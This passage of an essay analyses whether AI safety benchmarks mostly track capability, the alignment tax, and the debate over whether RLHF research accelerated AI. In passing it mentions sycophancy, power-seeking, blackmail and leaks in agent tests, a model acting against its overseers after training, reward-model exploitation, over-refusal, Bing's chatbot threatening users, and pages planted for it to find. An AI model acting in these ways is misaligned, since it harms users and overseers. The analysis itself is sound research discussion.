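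| Dangerous knowledge | | WMDP, −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability scores. Those with negative correlations mostly test how a model behaves or what harm it could help with. MACHIAVELLI measures power-seeking and harmful conduct in text adventure games. The sycophancy test measures whether a model repeats the user's opinion, which more capable models did more. WMDP tests knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks and counts correct answers against the model, so a negative correlation is expected.

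Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment benchmarks are very similar to capability benchmarks, and their results for human preferences are awkward for research on RLHF. Meng and colleagues used MT-Bench as one of their chat tests for SimPO, and TruthfulQA is often the closest thing to a safety test in papers on DPO. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two anonymous models' answers, which is much the same judgement that people make in RLHF.

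That conclusion is somewhat too strong for Chatbot Arena. The team used the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 0.675, as its standard. But it correlated the safety benchmarks with a combined capability score, which tracks any one capability benchmark better than another single benchmark would. If the combined score captures 71 per cent of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.71}$, or 0.84, with it. MT-Bench's correlation is close to this, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it. The sample is also small. A correlation of 0.62 among 26 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8, and the range is probably wider because this calculation assumes that models from the same family are independent.

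Calibration results can depend heavily on the choice of metric. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it reports 70 per cent confidence. Suppose one model is right on 90 per cent of questions and always reports 90 per cent confidence, while another is right on 60 per cent and always reports 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a second term, accuracy times one minus accuracy, to the squared calibration error. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, only because the first is more accurate. Researchers who compare models by Brier score are mostly measuring accuracy, even if they call it calibration.

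### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. They grouped these by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly, but mostly no more so than capability benchmarks from different groups, so tests of knowledge and reasoning were hard to tell apart. Safety benchmarks in the same group often ranked models differently.

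Their results support part of the 2024 study. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias. Results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

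Desai and colleagues left out any benchmark that needed human judges or more than one turn of conversation. This excludes Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, so their study can't update the two figures that matter most for RLHF. But they did find that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using a language model as judge predicted agreement between benchmarks better than covering the same subject did. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench all use such judges, so these chat tests may agree partly because their judges give high scores to similar answers.

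*PropensityBench* (2025) uses Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, to measure general capability. The paper reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's Arena rating and its safety, measured by its tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Slocum and colleagues likewise describe Arena-Hard as a measure of general-purpose capabilities, though several DPO papers use it to judge alignment. Researchers have thus used the same kind of test, and in Arena-Hard's case the same test, to measure both alignment and capability.

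For AI agents, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared a combined score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, with three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Correlation, 2024–25 models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Success at simulated retail tasks | 0.60 | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

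Models with higher knowledge scores did better at the tasks, but knowledge had no consistent relationship with safety. The changes in the last column could be due to chance. Models from different companies differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that a developer's choices affect safety.

The same team showed that small samples of models can easily give misleading correlations. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

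The safety benchmarks that capability doesn't explain also don't form one general measure of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data and found that many of these benchmarks had very low correlations with one another, though the three jailbreak tests agreed closely. A method that makes a model harder to jailbreak may therefore do nothing about sycophancy or power-seeking, and the ratio that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed would depend on which kind of safety a researcher used as the numerator.

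### What a correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues interpret a high correlation between safety and capability scores as a sign that the safety benchmark mostly measures capability. This is plausible for TruthfulQA, since a model that knows more facts can recognize more falsehoods. But greater capability might also make a model safer. For example, a model has to recognize that a disguised request is asking for a poison recipe before it can refuse.

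A third explanation is that companies that can afford the most computing can usually also afford the most human feedback. Scores on even a perfect test of how well a company had carried out safety training could then correlate strongly with capability and with the amount of computing used.

Negative correlations are just as ambiguous. AgentHarm, one of the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model that tries and fails can look safer than a more capable one that succeeds.

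Part of the argument in *Safetywashing* holds under any of these explanations. If a safety property reliably improves as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth will not solve. But this advice depends on the trend continuing and on the improvement arriving before someone deploys a model that needs it.

The correlations also compare different models, whereas a paper on preference learning usually changes one model. In the invented example, suppose the developers of model B use DPO to raise its chat win rate from 35 to 55 per cent, with no change in knowledge or mathematics. The correlation between capability and the chat test is still 0.7, so someone who saw only that figure might assume the training had made B more capable, even though its capabilities score had not changed.

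In Meng and colleagues' experiments, preference training raised TruthfulQA scores without any matching rise in general knowledge, even though TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.81 with capability across models. A general gain in ability is therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores, but it is unclear whether the models became more honest or only learned to choose more cautious answers.

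Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can avoid the problem by comparing methods on the same model. They doubt that this is enough, because researchers tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to prefer benchmarks with low correlations, but not to reclassify a paper that did make the fair comparison.

For that purpose, Hendrycks and Mazeika's original advice is better. They recommend measuring safety and general ability before and after training, and reporting both. *Safe RLHF* made a model both less harmful and more helpful. By this test, it had a capabilities externality if helpfulness counts as a general capability, as it does on their list. One could object that a model can become more helpful by refusing fewer harmless questions, without becoming more capable.

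### The alignment tax

Alignment training can also make a model less capable. Researchers call the loss an alignment tax, or a safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the model after its initial training on text and $\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts instead from the reference model, which dates from just before preference training.

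The choice of starting point can reverse the result. A model might average 60 on general tests after its initial training, 66 after learning to imitate good answers, and 63 after preference training. The alignment tax, or drop in score, is −3 (a gain) when measured from the initial training but 3 (a loss) when measured from the imitation stage. The second comparison is a better measure of preference training because it leaves out the effect of the imitation stage.

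The same paper measures alignment separately, as the share of unseen comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Two separate scores are better than a single win rate, but a model can improve its alignment score on comparisons unrelated to safety, such as those between two harmless summaries.

Evidence on how much alignment training reduces capability is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of this effect, which found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to the survey, Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the dataset that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. Methods for limiting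 the loss have helped, but a slight loss remains.

Bai and colleagues, however, reported almost no loss of capability for large models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data to improve its later behaviour had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The survey defines the alignment tax as an inevitable sacrifice, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews several kinds of evidence and argues against assuming that the loss is unavoidable. The view in *EvalSafetyGap* fits the results better, since the loss varies with the model, the data and the method.

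General tests can also miss the problem users notice most, which is a model refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Desai and colleagues found that models which did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of this over-refusal. Such a model may score the same as before on a chemistry exam but refuse more often when asked how bleach works.

### Adding abilities or drawing them out

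RLHF made models much more useful, even though it often leaves general test scores flat or slightly lower. One explanation is that it mainly draws out abilities a model already has, as well-chosen prompts did for GPT-3.

*EvalSafetyGap* discusses a related idea called the shallow alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, some post-training changes how a model responds, including what it refuses, more readily than it changes the model's broader knowledge and reasoning. Experiments on selected models are compatible with this, but they do not show that post-training affects only style or that it always leaves reasoning unchanged.

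The mathematics of RLHF gives only limited support to the view that training brings out abilities a model already has. The optimum only rescales the probabilities of answers, so an answer that was impossible before training stays impossible. But language models give almost every sequence of words some tiny probability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. With a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model would succeed about 2 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.05$, it would succeed 99.8 per cent of the time. Few people would say that the original model already had this ability.

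In practice, training would rarely get there directly, because a model making eight attempts per round would succeed in only about one round in 125,000. Developers could start with easier problems and work up, and a skill that the first model almost never showed might emerge in stages. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities therefore depends partly on how rare a skill must be in the first model to count as new.

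Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. A practical test for this is to give the original and trained models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

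Slocum and colleagues found this kind of narrowing after preference training. When they asked a model trained with DPO for very short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Their geometry example illustrates how the same uniformity can limit what a model gains from repeated attempts.

Scores on single attempts, such as R1-Zero's on competition mathematics, therefore can't show whether RLVR taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable. The difference may matter less for classifying papers than for understanding models. Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy on typical tasks as general capability. Most users ask a question only once, so for them a model is more capable if it can reliably do something it used to manage one time in twenty.

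## Whether RLHF research sped up AI development

A more reliable model is easier to sell, and sales and investment pay for stronger models. Some safety researchers therefore think RLHF brought advanced AI closer, regardless of its effect on test scores. This would be a capabilities externality caused by increased funding, so testing a model before and after RLHF cannot measure it.

The dispute involves three separate questions: what the researchers intended, what the method did, and what would have happened without their work. No one can answer any of them from a paper's subject label. If one conference had filed the InstructGPT paper under safety and another under language models, customers would still have used the same model. The safety label would match the researchers' stated motive but would not be evidence that they were sincere. Neither label would help anyone work out whether another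 company would have built the same thing a year later.

### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, defended the early RLHF research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. His post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, covers his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. People cannot always judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system might behave well in training and later act against its overseers too quickly for them to respond. He was already interested in possible remedies, such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. But these remedies also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that impractical. He wanted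 to show it could be done so that others would take an interest in the harder problems.

He gives several other reasons for starting with a simple method. Few people will take an interest in a failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail. Building the system also tests predictions about risk that would otherwise rest on argument. Much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from people took far too many judgements, so finding out how many it took would show which research was worth continuing.

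Responding to the charge that RLHF research sped up AI, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He compared avoiding RLHF in order to slow AI down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful.

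He also argued that a delay might only postpone progress. If nobody made language models easy to use, people would underestimate them for longer, then invest more abruptly once they realized what the models could do. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang.

In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He ranked himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but outside the top ten.

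The defence does not cover everything called RLHF research. Christiano rejected a "vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and wanted an argument that each project addresses an important failure. His examples of such projects include training models to answer correctly where people cannot easily check, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it does not give users. A version of DPO that uses less memory would not qualify without further argument, even though it improves on RLHF, which he helped to invent.

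### The $10 billion objection

The main reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared. He argued that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought that ChatGPT, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

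Habryka said he had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano and others had replied that if this were true, researchers interested in capabilities would already be working on it. Soon after InstructGPT was published, a post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people interested only in capabilities, because a much smaller model could do as well as a large one.

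Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought the estimate was too large. The founding of OpenAI, the release of GPT-3 and decisions at Google had affected investment too, and if each got that much credit, the total would far exceed the actual variation in spending.

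Christiano later conceded, in defence of Habryka's estimate, that effects do not add up in this way. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because the squares of the effects add up ($100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$). Habryka's figure is therefore possible, though not necessarily right.

### From dollars to weeks

The two men came closer to agreeing when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year and that new products caused half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20 per cent of the variation caused by new products to be worth $10 billion.

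Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised such a broad total by 2 to 5 per cent. They still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | 2 to 5 per cent | About $10 billion, a similar share |
| Effect of each extra dollar | No special multiplier | 3 to 5 times that of other AI spending, because more of it goes directly towards AGI |
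| Other assumptions | Effect depends on diminishing returns and the supply of skilled people | Some chance of a much larger effect through competition, and further investment that follows from the first |
| How far ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano thought the extra investment alone would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 turns one to two weeks into 3 to 10, which explains much of the gap between their estimates. Habryka based the factor on an earlier guess that a dollar spent on AI applications hastens AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at AGI, and said he was hugely uncertain.

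The investment total is also doubtful. Another commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI, each could employ about 55,000 people on it, out of total workforces of only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought a combined $50 billion was more likely. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share, but it would also weaken Habryka's case for that figure, which he had justified as a share of the variation in the total.

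These estimates are for the effect of ChatGPT's release, not of RLHF itself. If RLHF accounts for half of that effect, as Habryka thought, his range becomes 4 to 8 weeks. If a chatbot trained only on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, as Christiano thought, RLHF's share is close to zero. The numbers show where the two disagree, but they are too speculative for a precise estimate.

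Habryka also worried about competition, which an estimate of the speedup in weeks does not measure. He thought Microsoft and Google were less careful than the leading AGI laboratories, and feared that regulation would be harder with both of them racing. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome regulation that burdens smaller rivals.

### Two OpenAI models

Users could compare two versions of OpenAI's model that were trained differently. Commenters on Christiano's post described the training, citing OpenAI's model index. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate examples, apparently including the model-written answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, was also trained against a reward model with PPO. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement over text-davinci-002.

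Users' impressions varied. One person who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and much less change afterwards. Another, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue from the day it came out.

Even a careful comparison of the two models would not isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI warned in its index that models trained by the same method might use different data, and one commenter suggested that text-davinci-003 could have had other improvements. The older model is also a poor guide to what models would have been like without research on human feedback, because people's ratings helped choose its training examples. Comparing the two could at most show what the reinforcement learning step added.

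Average answer quality may also be a poor measure of RLHF's commercial value. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that a small difference in accuracy on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how profitable a model will be once hostile users get hold of it. Another commenter guessed that RLHF adds little to a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. If so, the improvement could have been modest, as Christiano claimed, and still have mattered commercially, as Habryka claimed.

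### Would good example conversations have been enough?

Habryka thought that writing enough good conversations for a model to imitate would be much harder than ranking the model's answers, especially if the goal was to prevent controversial statements. Christiano replied that written examples give developers finer control and that OpenAI had probably used them anyway. OpenAI's announcement confirms that it used written examples, but includes no comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained only on written conversations, so it doesn't show how much the rankings added.

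The best published evidence at the time came from narrower experiments. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization study, for example, training on comparisons beat imitation but took more human effort. This favours Habryka's view, but summarizing Reddit posts is very different from running a chatbot with millions of users.

Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, later claimed to have stronger evidence. In *What just happened?* (2026), he cites the finding that raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times its size, and wrongly says that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. The larger model was GPT-3 without that training, so the result shows the combined benefit of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, not how much RLHF added.

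### Microsoft's early Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. People called it Sydney, after its internal name, and it soon became known for threatening and insulting users. Habryka saw it as the missing comparison, a chatbot trained without RLHF. Relying on guesses by Gwern, he thought Microsoft had instead trained it for a few months to imitate chat transcripts. He called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

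Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Bing badly. Bing repeated itself a lot, which neither text-davinci-002 nor an early version of Google's LaMDA did, although both had been trained without reinforcement learning. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but was sceptical enough to suggest a bet. Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Bing could also search the web, and some users exploited this by planting pages for it to find.

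Ngo states as fact that Bing's chatbot had no RLHF, but gives no source. The table separates what OpenAI or Microsoft has disclosed from what remains uncertain. The first two rows rely on the commenters' quotations from OpenAI's index.

| System | Disclosed | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation training that used highly rated answers | Whether a model trained with RLHF wrote some of those answers |
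| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning against a reward model | What else OpenAI changed |
| ChatGPT | Imitation of written conversations, then RLHF | How popular it would have been without the RLHF |
| Early Bing chatbot | An early version of GPT-4, with web search | Whether it had any RLHF, and how good its training data were |

Bing Chat shows that a strong language model can make an alarming product. It is weak evidence about RLHF because it differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, its web access and perhaps the quality of its data.

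### Who else would have done it?

Christiano was confident that RLHF would have arrived without his team. He thought that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. He also thought that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and used RLHF "or something else equally good". Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading ChatGPT's creation. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman cared about safety too, and might have declined to work on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up sales. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have declined, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

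Habryka wanted examples from laboratories with no connection to OpenAI's safety researchers, and these are hard to find. Anthropic's founders and many of its early staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind trained its Sparrow chatbot with RLHF in 2022, but the project's leader, according to Ngo, was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind. Ngo quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, and then concluding, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." If even Hassabis had to see RLHF work first, other laboratories might have taken a while to try it, but this doesn't show that they never would have, particularly once InstructGPT was public and OpenAI's customers preferred it.

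One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm by improving capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters even if someone else would have done it eventually. He is right, but this applies to harms as well as benefits. If the research brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers had an extra year to study it and companies had an extra year to sell it. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, a commenter called counting only the good effects "a kind of accounting fraud".

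Christiano himself gave a good reason to doubt the benefit of starting early. Most of the follow-up research that RLHF was meant to enable did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with much smaller models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited small models.

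Christiano also thought that the more serious charge against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all. According to Ngo, when OpenAI's early models struggled to follow instructions, some of the people working on human feedback wanted stronger ones. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, justified building larger models partly as a way to have useful conversations with them about human values. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. If wanting better models for alignment research did encourage OpenAI to build GPT-3, that may have accelerated AI more than the reward models did, and comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would not reveal this effect.

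### Motives and organizations

Christiano's motives are fairly well documented. He first wrote about the approach in 2015, before he worked full-time at OpenAI and long before it made any money, and the 2017 paper mentions concern about misalignment. Ngo complains that the papers look much like what a far-sighted capabilities researcher would have written, and that sincere people are good at finding safety reasons for work they already want to do. He doesn't claim that Christiano was secretly trying to build products.

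Ngo's clearest example is WebGPT, a 2021 project that let a language model browse the web. Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment research because a model that could look things up might be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT already used a question-and-answer format and RLHF, and a member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". The researchers who joined to make models more honest may have been sincere, but their code still went into ChatGPT.

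Reboot, a publication about technology, accepts that OpenAI's staff are genuinely interested in the research and its effects on society. But it argues that an organization's objectives differ from those of its members, and that revenue will always be one of OpenAI's objectives. A researcher's truthful account of why they worked on RLHF therefore may not explain why the company paid for it.

### Assessments since 2024

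In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He wrote that it predicts what raters will like and that a language model soon learns to exploit it, so developers cannot run RLHF for long. He thought nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards on open-ended tasks. This supports Christiano's view that RLHF mainly made models more useful and did little for the abilities most relevant to danger. A month later OpenAI introduced o1, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks became a major source of new abilities. Experience with RLHF probably made that step easier, but it is hard to say by how much.

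In a post that Ngo quotes, Irving explained why he moved from DeepMind to the UK's AI Security Institute. He wrote that safety work inside AI companies "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress". He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks were correct in many cases, but they made him uneasy.

Ngo's verdict in 2026 is much harsher. He thinks ChatGPT's launch was one of the events that most accelerated AI, and that most of RLHF's promised successors never came. Companies increasingly used AI systems to judge other AI systems instead of developing principled ways for people to check them. He particularly criticizes the argument from overhangs. Its supporters assumed that something else would limit progress later, but safety advocates found reasons to accelerate one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public awareness. Many of them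 now also take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone, so that a hardware shortage would not limit it.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo by defending RLHF as the right first step. Without a simple method to compare against, researchers who tested debate could not tell whether the debate itself had helped or only the human labels that came with it. Marks also thinks progress on alignment will inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems. Showing that RLHF sped up AI therefore does not show that it did more harm than good. But Marks agreed with Ngo that the overhang arguments, which are one part of Christiano's case, look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

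Ngo declined to add up the benefits and harms, because he does not think anyone can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of mainstream alignment research, had praised one of the early papers. Yudkowsky liked that Stiennon and colleagues had predicted that too much optimization would make summaries worse, and then measured how much. Ngo said this moved him some way towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet at the time and looked bad only in hindsight.
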